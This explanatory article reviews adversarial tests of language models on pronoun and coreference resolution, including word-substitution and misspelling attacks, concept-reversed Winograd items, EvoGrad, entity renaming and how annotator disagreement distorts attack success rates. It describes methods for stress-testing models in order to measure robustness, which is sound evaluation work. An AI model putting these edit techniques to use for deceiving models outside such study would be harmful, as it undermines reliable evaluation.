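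Obstinate examples need a label check too, because the edit must change the correct answer, not just the meaning. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that searches a model's whole vocabulary for substitutes that leave its prediction unchanged. Many of the substitutes also worked on GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But one edit turns "The women are doing yoga" into "The women are doing burg", which is nonsense, so it isn't clear what the model should have answered. The attack uses GPT-2 to check whether the meaning has changed, but this doesn't show whether the correct answer has changed.

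### How fixing one error can cause the other

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) is a study of both errors in models that read handwritten digits. They call a distance measure *aligned* with the correct answer if every input with the same answer as x is closer to x than any input with a different answer.

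Word overlap is not aligned for the Sid sentence, because the sentence shares more words with its twin than with a faithful paraphrase. A model trained to give the same answer to every sentence at least as close as the paraphrase must get the twin wrong. If developers limit this training to sentences closer than the twin, the model may still fail on the paraphrase.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task. With such a distance, a program could take one example of each answer and give any new input the label of the closer example. For Winograd sentences, comparing these distances would be enough to resolve the pronouns.

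One of the digit models was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images, however anyone changed the pixels within a fixed limit. Tramèr and colleagues edited images by hand within that limit, trying to make people see a different digit. The model agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. The guarantee still held, but it preserved the original label on images that now showed something else.

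Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models trained on entailment. They compared several training methods, then attacked each model with synonyms and with antonyms. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

| Model | Training | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
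| BERT | On attack outputs (A2T) | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT | With random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | On attack outputs (A2T) | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa | With random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 27.3% | 38.7% |

The balanced method is their own. It adds a penalty to ordinary training:

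α·d(x, x_s) + β·max(0, m − d(x, x_a)),

where x_s is a version of x with synonyms, x_a a version with an antonym, and d the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The first term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original, and α and β set the weight of each term.

SAFER made both models more obstinate, but A2T made synonym attacks less successful with almost no effect on antonym attacks, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Part of the problem may be that Chen and colleagues took SAFER's synonyms from word vectors learned from context, which often place opposites close together. The training may therefore have taught the models to ignore some real changes of meaning.

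Some of the antonym attack's successes may also be false alarms, because a model can be right to keep its answer after the edit. Chen and colleagues point out that "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still implies outdoor activities if "great" becomes "bad".

### Familiar questions with new answers

Newer models still make errors, particularly on questions that resemble ones they have seen. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that the obvious answer became correct. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

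Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped the least. Models did better on riddles they could recite more of from memory, but worse on the altered versions of those riddles. The Winograd collection has been online for years, so models could easily make the same error on edited versions of its sentences.

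The models in that experiment ran without extended reasoning, but other tests suggest that reasoning does not fully solve the problem. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), reasoning models answered an altered puzzle with the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit problem in which the rabbits are "permanently infertile". A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and answered with the usual growing population.

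An experimenter still has to make the edit look intentional. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed words such as "max" to "min" in programming problems, and 54% of the resulting programs no longer passed the original tests. They count these programs as having adapted to the change, although a broken program would also fail. The prompts kept the original function names, which could contradict the new instructions. With neutral names, the share rose to 66%. A model might reasonably treat a single changed word as a typo, so *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) includes a condition with a note in the prompt that the problem is correct as written.

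### Winogradversarial

A model trained on many complete Winograd pairs could learn that a changed special word means a changed answer, without learning why. Abramson and Emami (2022), in *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring*, test for this with Winogradversarial, a small set that one of them wrote by hand. Each item has a sentence with a blank, two candidates and a correct answer. Each sentence also has a partner that differs in one word, as in a Winograd pair, but both partners have the same answer:

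- Jordan wanted to appear nice to Jim so _ ate some breath mints.
- Jordan wanted to appear nice to Jim so _ offered some breath mints.

Jordan fills the blank both times. A rule that freezes the special word would block this edit along with the harmful ones.

Abramson and Emami tested models in two ways. They trained some on WinoGrande first, and they scored others with no extra training, using a *pseudo-log-likelihood*. This score hides each token of the completed sentence s in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens:

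PLL(s) = Σ log P(sₜ | all the other tokens of s).

The candidate that gives the sentence a higher score is the model's answer.

| Model (large version) | After training on WinoGrande | No extra training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45% | 55% |
| RoBERTa | 50% | 60% |
| ALBERT | 55% | 65% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 55% |

A bigger version of ALBERT scored 80% with no extra training.

The set has only 20 sentences, in ten pairs, so each sentence counts for five percentage points. Someone guessing would get 12 or more right about a quarter of the time. Abramson and Emami agree that the results in the table are not particularly meaningful by themselves. The 80% score is harder to attribute to luck. The chance of getting at least 16 right with 20 independent guesses is 0.6%, but a model that gives the same answer to both sentences of a pair in effect guesses only ten times, and has a 5.5% chance of reaching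 80%.

Per-sentence accuracy also can't show whether a model has learned the bad habit of switching its answer between the two sentences in a pair. A model that always switched would get exactly one sentence right in each pair and score 50%, the same as random guessing on average. The share of pairs with both sentences right would distinguish the switching model from a guesser, since the guesser would get both right in a quarter of pairs and the switching model in none.

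Some of the handwritten items are flawed. In one, the reader must decide whether people or salt tablets "sweat a lot", which breaks the Winograd requirement that the candidates' basic properties not give away the answer. In another, a TV is more valuable than an iPad, "so I decided to buy" one of them. The recorded answer is the TV, but a buyer short of money might choose the iPad.

### The Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge

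*Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the special word and changes the candidates. In the original pair, a man couldn't lift his son because "he" was so weak, or so heavy. The paper replaces the man with a bodybuilder and the son with a frail senior. "Weak" still refers to the person trying to lift, and "heavy" to the person being lifted. But "weak" is now associated with "frail senior" and "heavy" with "bodybuilder", so word association gives the wrong answer in both versions.

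They built the set in three steps:

1. Annotators looked for new candidates for the 273 Winograd questions. The new candidates had to suggest the wrong answer, leave the reasoning unchanged and make Flan-T5 11B, a language model, answer wrongly. The annotators managed this for 101 questions.
2. A language model generated more candidate pairs, using the hand-written ones as examples.
3. Two graduate students in language processing independently checked that each generated item made sense, required the same reasoning and suggested the wrong answer.

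Annotators disagreed in fewer than 7.5% of cases, mostly about whether an item was reasonable or misleading enough. The team discarded those items. They report no human accuracy on the finished set.

The paper gives the set's size as 410 examples in one place and "around 500" in another. Its percentages fit 410 generated questions plus about 100 hand-written ones, which would explain both figures.

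The table gives accuracy on single questions and, after the slash, the share of pairs in which both twins were answered correctly. Han, Fang and colleagues used an early GPT-3.5 and a GPT-4 model from April 2024.

| Model | Worked example in prompt | Original collection | Hand-written reversals | Generated reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 73.9% / 64.7% | 60.7% / 47.1% | 51.0% / 40.5% |
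| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 75.0% / 65.4% | 63.7% / 49.0% | 63.4% / 49.8% |
| GPT-4 | No | 85.9% / 80.9% | 53.9% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 28.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 91.9% / 86.0% | 76.5% / 68.6% | 74.6% / 60.9% |

The drops are large, but the scores being compared come from different sets of questions. The original column covers the whole collection, while the hand-written reversals cover only the questions that annotators could rewrite to defeat Flan-T5. Choosing questions because a model fails on them also favours those with unclear answers, as in an automatic attack. A fairer baseline would be the score on the original versions of the rewritten questions.

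A rule that froze the answer options would have blocked all of these edits and hidden the problem. A rule that froze only named entities would have allowed many of them, since "man" and "son" are not names, but a strict similarity limit would probably still reject replacing "man" with "bodybuilder". Consistent renaming wouldn't have found the problem either, because "Paul" doesn't suggest weakness any more than "Sid" does. To test whether a model relies on what the candidates are usually like, a tester has to change the candidates' descriptions and check the answer.

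Han, Fang and colleagues also tried to fix the errors with a prompt they call Abstraction-of-Thought. The prompt includes a worked example that restates the question in general terms before answering it. Following this example, the model should replace the bodybuilder and the senior with "PersonX" and "PersonY". The table gives accuracy on the hand-written questions.

| Worked example shows | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
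|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 62.7% | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 58.8% | 76.5% | 48.0% |
| Abstraction | 70.6% | 78.4% | 52.9% |

The prompt clearly helped GPT-3.5, but Llama answered only about two more questions correctly with it than with ordinary reasoning. On the generated questions, Mistral did slightly worse with the prompt (42.2%) than with a plain example (44.6%).

Abstraction may not fully explain the gain. The example in the abstraction prompt has a "tasty fish" that eats a worm, while the ordinary reasoning example just has a fish, so only the abstraction prompt shows the model that a description can mislead. Wording mattered too, since two other versions of the abstraction prompt scored 65.7% and 61.8%. The method also fails when the restatement keeps the misleading trait. In one printed case, the model restated the candidates as a "strong individual" and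 a "weak individual", then chose the frail senior for both twins.

### EvoGrad

Sun and Emami built EvoGrad from a mix of edits that keep the answer and edits that change it. They started with seven sentences from the Winograd collection and seven from WinoGrande. Every model they tested had answered all 14 correctly. People edited these sentences one word at a time to make 182 items. The researchers then used ChatGPT to expand the set to 1,414 items, and automatically substituted WordNet synonyms to bring it to 3,691.

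In one original sentence, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup "until _ was full", and the answer is the cup. A ChatGPT version ends with "until _ was empty", which changes the answer to the bottle. In a WordNet version, the water comes from a "feeding bottle".

To measure how far an edited sentence can stray before a model fails, Sun and Emami introduced *error depth*. The depth of an item is the number of words that differ from the original sentence. If a model makes n errors, at depths d₁ to dₙ, then

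error depth = (d₁ + … + dₙ) ÷ n.

Errors at depths 5, 5 and 6 give 16 ÷ 3 = 5.33.

Sun and Emami describe error depth as the number of changes before the model's first mistake, but the formula averages over all its mistakes. A higher value therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more stable model. If a sentence has ten edited versions, at depths 1 to 10, a model that fails on all ten has an error depth of 5.5, while a far better model that fails only on the first has an error depth of 1. In the published results, BERT trained on WinoGrande has a greater error depth than RoBERTa (7.3 against 6.4), but RoBERTa is much more accurate on WinoGrande itself.

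Reporting accuracy separately at each depth would avoid the problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) similarly plots accuracy against the level of editing for school maths problems and identifies a "collapse point". A model's collapse point depended on the kind of edit, so using a single depth for all edits would hide much of this variation.

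GPT-3.5, given 30 worked examples in its prompt, did best on EvoGrad, with 65.0% on the larger validation set and an error depth of 7.2. Three human annotators averaged 92.8%. The GPT-3.5 version dates from June 2023, and there seem to be no published EvoGrad scores for newer models, so the 65.0% is now only of historical interest.

Even as a historical figure, it is less reliable than the set's size suggests. The 526 validation items apparently derive from only two of the 14 original sentences, so they are far from independent.

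### Difficulty or robustness

A lower score on edited items may mean only that they are harder. A model could get a sentence about a bodybuilder too weak to lift someone wrong because the idea is unusual, without relying on any shortcut. The choice of items can also exaggerate the drop. Some of the models' correct answers to EvoGrad's original sentences were probably lucky guesses, and a model that guessed right on the original may guess wrong on the edited version.

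Paired items help because different faults produce different patterns of right and wrong answers:

| How the model chooses | Winograd twins | Winogradversarial pair | Concept-reversed twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the sentences | Both right | Both right | Both right |
| Never changes its choice | One right | Both right or both wrong | One right |
| Changes its choice whenever a word changes | Both right or both wrong | One right | Both right or both wrong |
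| Follows word association | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Both wrong |

On the same pairs, people got 50.5% of the original riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. The altered riddles were easier for people, so general difficulty can't explain why the models did worse on them.

The evidence from concept-reversed pairs is less clear. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer is twice the difference between single and pair accuracy. For GPT-4 without a worked example, that share is 2 × (54.6 − 28.3) ≈ 53% on the generated questions, compared with 10% on the original collection. GPT-4 got both questions right in 28% of the generated pairs and both wrong in 19%. Independent guessing would give one right answer in 50% of pairs, two in 25% and none in 25%, so these results are as consistent with the questions being too hard for GPT-4 as with misleading cues.

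But one worked example raised the share of pairs in which GPT-4 got both questions right from 28% to 61%. So GPT-4 was able to answer many of these questions, and difficulty alone doesn't explain its failures. To separate the two explanations properly, an experimenter would give both models and people the original and reversed versions of each pair. If people did equally well on both versions and a model did worse on the reversed one, that drop would be much better evidence that the model relied on the usual associations.

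## Pronoun resolution in ordinary text

Almost all the pronoun items so far were written to test readers or machines. A newspaper report, by contrast, may refer to the same person a dozen times, by full name, surname, description or pronoun. These expressions, called *mentions*, form a *reference chain*. An edit that looks harmless in its own sentence can break the chain several sentences later.

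Much of the research on English uses the CoNLL-2012 data, a set of news, conversations and web text from the OntoNotes collection, in which experts have marked the chains. A system has to find the chains itself. Its score, the CoNLL F1, averages three measures of how well its chains match the marked ones, and a perfect match scores 100.

### Editing the mentions

Chai, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Coreference Resolution Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, edited the mentions in this data and left the rest of the text alone. Their program selected each word in a mention with probability 0.5 and tried to change it in one of six ways:

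- It swapped neighbouring letters ("peolpe"), deleted letters ("rse" for "rise"), or replaced a letter with a lookalike ("emergeňcy").
- It replaced the word with a synonym ("next" became "upcoming"), a narrower term or *hyponym* ("people" became "workers"), or a broader term or *hypernym* ("pigeon" became "bird").

The replacement words came from WordNet. An algorithm first guessed which sense of the original word the text used, to avoid replacements that belonged to another sense. The results show the average effect of such changes, not an attack success rate, because the program didn't search for edits that fooled a particular system.

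| System | Unedited | After spelling changes | After word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 57.10 | 41.24 | 51.40 |
| Coarse-to-fine, a neural system | 72.96 | 55.08 | 64.99 |
| The same with BERT | 73.38 | 55.63 | 67.54 |
| The same with SpanBERT | 77.43 | 58.44 | 70.80 |

The spelling changes did more damage than the word changes, partly because they affected 46% of the mentions rather than 24%. But the BERT version's performance also fell about 1.6 times as much per edited mention with spelling changes. People can usually read through such errors, so most labels on the misspelled text should still be valid.

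The word changes are harder to judge. The BERT version scored 69.1 after synonyms, 67.9 after hyponyms and 65.6 after hypernyms. Chai and colleagues attribute the drops to the model's poor knowledge of how words relate, since a good system should link "a pigeon" to "the bird". But they report no human check of the edited chains, and broader terms may also have broken more of them.

In one of their examples of a repeated word, a text calls the same man "the first African-American president of the US" and later "the 44th president of the US". If a program replaces "president" with "leader", a reader would probably still recognize him as "the 44th leader of the US", but "the first African-American leader of the US" describes somebody else or nobody. A broader term fits more people, so it can stop picking out the right one, especially after words like "first" or "only". A narrower term can add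 a false fact, as when "workers" replaces "people", since not all people are workers.

Part of the drop does seem to reflect a real weakness. When Chai and colleagues replaced half the training texts with synonym-edited versions, the score on hypernyms rose from 65.6 to 69.2, recovering almost half the loss. Training on synonyms shouldn't help with chains that the edits had broken. However, some of the gain may have come from edited mentions that appeared in both the training and test texts, as Chai and colleagues point out.

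### Renaming a whole chain

Consistent renaming lowered the score of the same coarse-to-fine system much less. *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training* (Subramanian and Roth, 2019) replaced the names of people and places with names the system had not seen in training, and the score fell from 72.96 to 71.84.

They used the marked chains to keep each new name consistent. For each person, their program found the longest form of the name in the chain, replaced the first name and surname separately, and used the pronouns to help choose a suitable first name. For example, "President Clinton" became "President Golia". The program never gave two people the same new surname.

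Subramanian and Roth did not rename organisations because a new name has to fit the descriptions in the rest of the chain. If a text later calls Toyota "the carmaker", replacing "Toyota" with a bank's name would make it unclear what "the carmaker" refers to.

The small net loss may hide larger changes in both directions. *What's in a Name?* replaced every occurrence of one person's name in each of 210 OntoNotes documents, trying 50 new names per document. A BERT system scored 76.47 on the affected chains with the original names, 60.91 with the worst new names and 87.85 with the best. It gave the same output for all 50 names in only 13% of the documents.

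In unmarked text, an attacker has to find the occurrences another way. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) describes a program that splits names into first names and surnames and replaces matching strings in the passage, question and answer. String matching handles "Ms Ortiz" after "Maria Ortiz", but it misses nicknames and can't distinguish two people with the same surname.

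### When freezing the names is not enough

Consider this invented passage:

"Maria Ortiz, the transport minister, met Laura Chen, who leads the rail union, on Monday. The minister arrived an hour late. She apologised to reporters afterwards."

"She" is Ortiz. Suppose an attack must leave all names and pronouns unchanged, and it replaces "minister" in the second sentence with the broader term "leader":

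"Maria Ortiz, the transport minister, met Laura Chen, who leads the rail union, on Monday. The leader arrived an hour late. She apologised to reporters afterwards."

Most readers would now think that Chen arrived late and apologised. The edited sentence contains no name or pronoun, and the sentence with the pronoun hasn't changed, so the edit breaks none of the rules for a single sentence.

Replacing "minister" with "secretary" in both sentences would be safe. As with a name, the attack must replace a description everywhere in the chain, and the new description must not fit anyone else. But the program has to know which descriptions refer to which person, and that is the problem the target model is supposed to solve.

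An edit can break more pairs in a longer chain. A chain of n mentions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that refer to the same thing, and an edit that separates k mentions from the rest breaks k(n − k) of them. In the Ortiz passage, the edit separates "the minister" and "she" from the name, which breaks two of the three pairs. Splitting a chain of ten mentions in half breaks 25 of its 45 pairs.

Many coreference chains also contain no name to freeze. *Named Person Coreference in English News* (2018) found that, in the news and magazine parts of OntoNotes, named people account for 15.4% of chains, organisations for 11.4%, places such as cities and countries for 11.4%, and dates for 4.2%. More than half the chains are therefore in none of these groups.

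### Winograd scores and ordinary text

Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested whether systems that do well on Winograd-style items also do well on *attested* text, which people wrote for purposes other than research. They converted 11 datasets to one format, in which each item has the sentence with the pronoun, up to two sentences before it, and two candidates, exactly one of which is correct.

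They call the idea they tested the challenge set assumption. Let U(θ, D) be the accuracy of system θ on dataset D, and let C be a set of supposedly harder items. The assumption is that for any two systems θ and φ,

U(θ, C) > U(φ, C) implies U(θ, D) > U(φ, D).

Llama 3.1 70B, given 32 worked examples, was compared with Maverick, a smaller system trained on OntoNotes to find coreference chains. The table leaves out the smallest dataset, which has only 33 items.

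| Dataset | Type of text | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Attested | 96% | 87% |
| OntoGUM | Attested | 90% | 84% |
| PreCo | Attested | 94% | 88% |
| ARRAU | Attested | 90% | 87% |
| GAP | Attested | 88% | 77% |
| KnowRef | Altered forum posts | 87% | 73% |
| DPR | Winograd-style | 78% | 82% |
| SuperGLUE version of the Winograd items | Winograd-style | 73% | 77% |
| Winograd collection | Winograd-style | 71% | 82% |
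| WinoGrande, with pronouns in the blanks | Winograd-style | 60% | 80% |

Llama beats Maverick on Winograd items, which are supposed to be harder, but does worse than Maverick on attested text. The assumption therefore fails, although Llama isn't generally worse on attested text than on Winograd items.

Maverick's lead on OntoNotes warrants some caution because the training and test texts share many words. A version of Maverick trained on PreCo scored only 71% on OntoNotes, well below Llama. But the version trained on OntoNotes also beat Llama on four attested datasets it had not trained on, although the three-point gap on ARRAU could be due to chance.

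Porada and Cheung suggest that Winograd items suit language models because the right candidate is also the one that sounds most plausible in place of the pronoun. In attested text, gender or number often helps identify the referent. In one PreCo passage, a wife hides her lover in the closet of "her bedroom", and "her" almost certainly does not refer to the lover if he is a man. Such labels are safer than Winograd labels because an edit that leaves everyone's gender clear is unlikely to change the answer.

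The comparison measures accuracy on unedited text, so it doesn't show how robust either system is to edits. The format also excludes passages that mention the correct person or thing several times before the pronoun, including the Ortiz passage and many others in which an edit could break a chain.

Language models have since improved at finding whole chains, at least when trained for the task. In a 2025 competition covering many languages, the best entry in the language-model track scored 62.96, against 75.84 for the overall winner. Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, trained Gemma 3 27B for the next edition and scored 74.32, placing first in that track and third overall. The two editions used different sets of texts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

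### Disagreement about what counts as coreference

Porada includes the comparison of the 11 datasets in his thesis and concludes that researchers often make broader claims than their coreference tests support. One reason is that datasets define coreference differently. A PreCo text says that melting permafrost can destroy "trees", and later that "trees" fall into holes. PreCo links the two mentions, but OntoNotes usually doesn't link general nouns of this kind. A model trained on OntoNotes didn't link them, which is an error only under PreCo's rules.

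An edit can therefore change the correct label in one dataset and not in another. For example, changing "the trees" to "trees" might remove a link under OntoNotes' rules but not under PreCo's. An attack has to follow the definition that the original annotators used.

Porada also concludes that language models are powerful but fragile. He argues that replacing "Robert" with "my friend" should not change whom "he" refers to. His evidence is indirect, since he tested how models rated the plausibility of simple events when he replaced a word with broader terms. For example, a model might rate a person breathing as plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible. The models were based on RoBERTa, and he notes that larger ones have since judged plausibility better. Replacing a name with "my friend" also doesn't always preserve the meaning, because a longer text may mention more than one friend.

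### Items with no single right answer

Some labels are invalid even before anyone edits the text, because the pronoun is ambiguous. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used 1,930 sentences built from templates, about half of them deliberately ambiguous. In "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him," "him" could be either man. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question," "he" is probably Matthew.

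They asked models whom the pronoun referred to, either with a plain question or with permission to answer "ambiguous".

| Who answered | Clear items answered correctly | Ambiguous items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, with permission | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with permission | 86.2% | 5.5% |
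| o3, with permission | 41.6% | 73.2% |

No prompt made a model good at both resolving clear pronouns and recognising ambiguous ones. The scoring favours people, whom Shore and colleagues present as balancing the two well. People could answer "probably Matthew", which counted as correct on a clear item and as recognising ambiguity on an ambiguous one. Somebody who always gave the right name with "probably" would therefore score 100% on both. When only "definitely" counted, people were right on 50.9% of the clear items, so even many of those are less than certain.

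Readers disagree about ordinary text as well as these artificial sentences. In *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD*, Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues (2026) had three Czech speakers find the antecedents of 1,024 expressions in newspapers and recorded conversations. All three agreed on the antecedent for 49% of the expressions, and for only 38% when the expression was the Czech word for "it". But the researchers had deliberately favoured hard cases. Where five automatic systems had given the same antecedent, the three readers agreed 66% of the time.

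Readers disagreed about a broader term in a review of a Renault. The journalist first wrote "car" and then "the vehicle itself", which one reader took to mean the car that was tested and another took to mean the model in general. A program that replaces "car" with "vehicle" could create the same ambiguity.

Annotators can disagree about a text that isn't ambiguous. Nedoluzhko and colleagues cite an expert review of a sample from an English collection, which found real ambiguity in only about 9% of mentions. The other disagreements came from annotators' mistakes and the limits of the labelling scheme.

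### Counting an attack as successful

Even if only 9% of pronouns are ambiguous, they can distort an attack success rate. Suppose a model resolves every clear pronoun correctly, before and after any edit. Out of 1,000 pronouns, 90 are ambiguous, and the model happens to match the recorded answer on 45 of them. The attack then starts from 955 answers scored as correct. If it changes the model's answer on all 45, its measured success rate is 4.7%, even though the model has made no mistakes.

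An error after an edit should therefore count as a successful attack only if readers of the unedited text agree on the recorded answer and readers of the edited text agree on the same person or thing, allowing for consistent renaming. When calculating the success rate, the experimenter should also exclude items on which readers disagree before the edit. Both groups of readers need "unclear" as an option, as the experts had when they reviewed the hand-edited Winograd sentences.

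Replacing these readers with a model is risky. If GPT-4o judged edited texts as it judged the template sentences, it would reject more than half of the valid edits when allowed to answer "ambiguous". Asked the plain question without that option, it would name somebody in about three-quarters of the ambiguous texts, and some of those names would match the recorded answer by chance. Newer models may do better.

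The wording of the question also matters. Porada and Cheung treat the most recent mention as the antecedent, which is common practice. In the Ortiz passage, a reader following that practice would answer "the minister" before the edit and "the leader" after it. The pronoun still refers to whoever arrived late, so the link appears intact. The change from Ortiz to Chen would show only if the reader had to name the person.
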